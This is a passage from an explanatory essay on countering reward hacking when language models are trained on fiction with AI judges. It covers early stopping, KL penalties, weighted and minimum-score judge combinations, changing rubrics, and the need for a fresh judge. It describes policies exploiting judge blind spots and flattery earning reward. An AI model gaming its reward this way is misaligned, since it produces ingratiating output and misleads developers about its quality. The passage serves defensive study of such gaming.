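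### Stopping earlier or staying closer to the start

When a gap is a difference in taste, the developer can choose one audience or train a separate version for each. The remaining responses are for gaming.

The easiest remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint. Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Stopping near the peak keeps the early gains but doesn't repair the judge, so a model trained for longer will exploit the same weakness again. The developer also needs a trustworthy reference score to find the peak.

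Another response is to penalize KL divergence from the starting model, though this didn't prevent the eventual decline in Liu and colleagues' experiment. When Motwani and colleagues added such a penalty to their own method, the trained model's win rate against the starting model on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts judged by GPT-5.2, dropped from 73.9% to 50.5%, which removed almost the entire gain. They report only one version of the penalty, and a weaker one might have kept more of the gain. But no KL penalty can distinguish a better story from a more ingratiating one if both are equally far from the starting model.

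### Combining judges

A second judge helps most when it measures something the first one misses. For example, adding ArtifactReward to a preference score raised the pictures' realism scores. The GPT-4o release shows that combining judges can also make results worse.

Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score from the main judge by 2 points and raises its score from user ratings by 3. If the main judge has 80% of the weight, flattery changes the reward by 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the change is +0.5, so training encourages it. The change becomes positive when user ratings have more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI hasn't published its weights in either post, but this is how adding a signal that is useful by itself could cancel the effect of another.

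Using the lowest of the judges' scores avoids this problem, because a higher score from one judge can't make up for a lower score from another. It doesn't protect against flaws that all the judges share. If the judges represent readers with different tastes, using the lowest score also pushes the policy towards unobjectionable stories that may not strongly appeal to any of them.

### Changing the criteria during training

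A policy has less time to exploit a criterion if the reward soon shifts toward others. Motwani and colleagues' method, Rubric Curriculum RL, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The average reward across the eight stories is therefore always one half, so the policy can't raise it by giving every story the same feature that the judge favors.

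The main result for the trained Qwen3-4B's stories is a 70.5% win rate against the starting model's. Three professional annotators judged them, all native English speakers who had "engaged with creative writing", which could describe a novelist or a keen reader. Each compared 500 pairs in random order, without knowing which model had written which story, and they were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs. With 500 pairs, chance could shift the win rate by only about 4 points either way, so these three people clearly preferred the trained model, but they are too few to show what readers in general prefer.

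The annotators' preference also doesn't show that changing the criteria helped, because they never compared the method with training on a fixed rubric. Only language models made that comparison, by judging each method's stories against the starting model's. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 preferred the new method's stories 69%, 59% and 65% of the time, and the fixed rubric's stories 61%, 52% and 54% of the time. The gain therefore also appeared with new model judges. But when Claude 4.5 Opus scored stories individually, it gave the new method's stories a slightly lower score than the starting model's, 40.0 compared with 40.8.

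Further tests suggest that for fiction, most of the benefit came from comparing stories in pairs:

| Training | Win rate on FictionBench |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% |
| Changing criteria, separate scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, pairs | 69.6% |
| Changing criteria, pairs | 73.9% |

Three other orders of the criteria gave between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the choice of order mattered about as much as having a changing rubric. But on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, changing the criteria with separate scores improved the result by 13.4%, almost as much as the full method (14.6%) and more than a fixed rubric (8.3%). Motwani and colleagues suggest that separate scores work well there because medical criteria are easier to verify.

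The changing criteria may still have helped keep the stories varied. With the full method, entropy stayed at 93% of its starting value, and the score for repeated phrases fell from 11.5 to 7.5. But one of the sample stories contains the line "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror," the kind of contrast that the critics in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" complain about. The starting model's story for the same prompt also uses this kind of contrast. Annotators who see one pair of stories at a time can't tell how often such contrasts recur.

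*AMARIS* (2026) has a language model revise the rubric in response to what happens during training. The model can lower the weight of basic tasks that the policy has mastered, or switch to a defensive strategy. It can't change one part of the rubric, the anchor, which includes criteria such as a penalty for sycophancy. The anchor should stop the target from drifting, as long as its criteria are sound.

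### Why a repaired reward needs a fresh judge

After any of these repairs, the reference judge that exposed the original problem is a poor choice for checking the result. Suppose the training judge has ten weaknesses and the reference judge can detect six of them. The developer fixes those six and trains again. The policy can now exploit only the four that the reference judge misses, so the two scores will rise together even if the policy is gaming the reward as much as before. A new judge that also detects six in ten, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would probably detect two or three of the remaining four.

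The problem gets worse with each round of repairs. In a 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University warn that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

The fresh judge must meet the same independence rules as the first and have had no part in choosing the repair. For a story-writing model, the best candidates are readers from the intended audience who haven't rated any of its earlier stories. Developers should set some of these readers aside before the first training run, because after several repairs there may be few left who haven't helped choose a repair.
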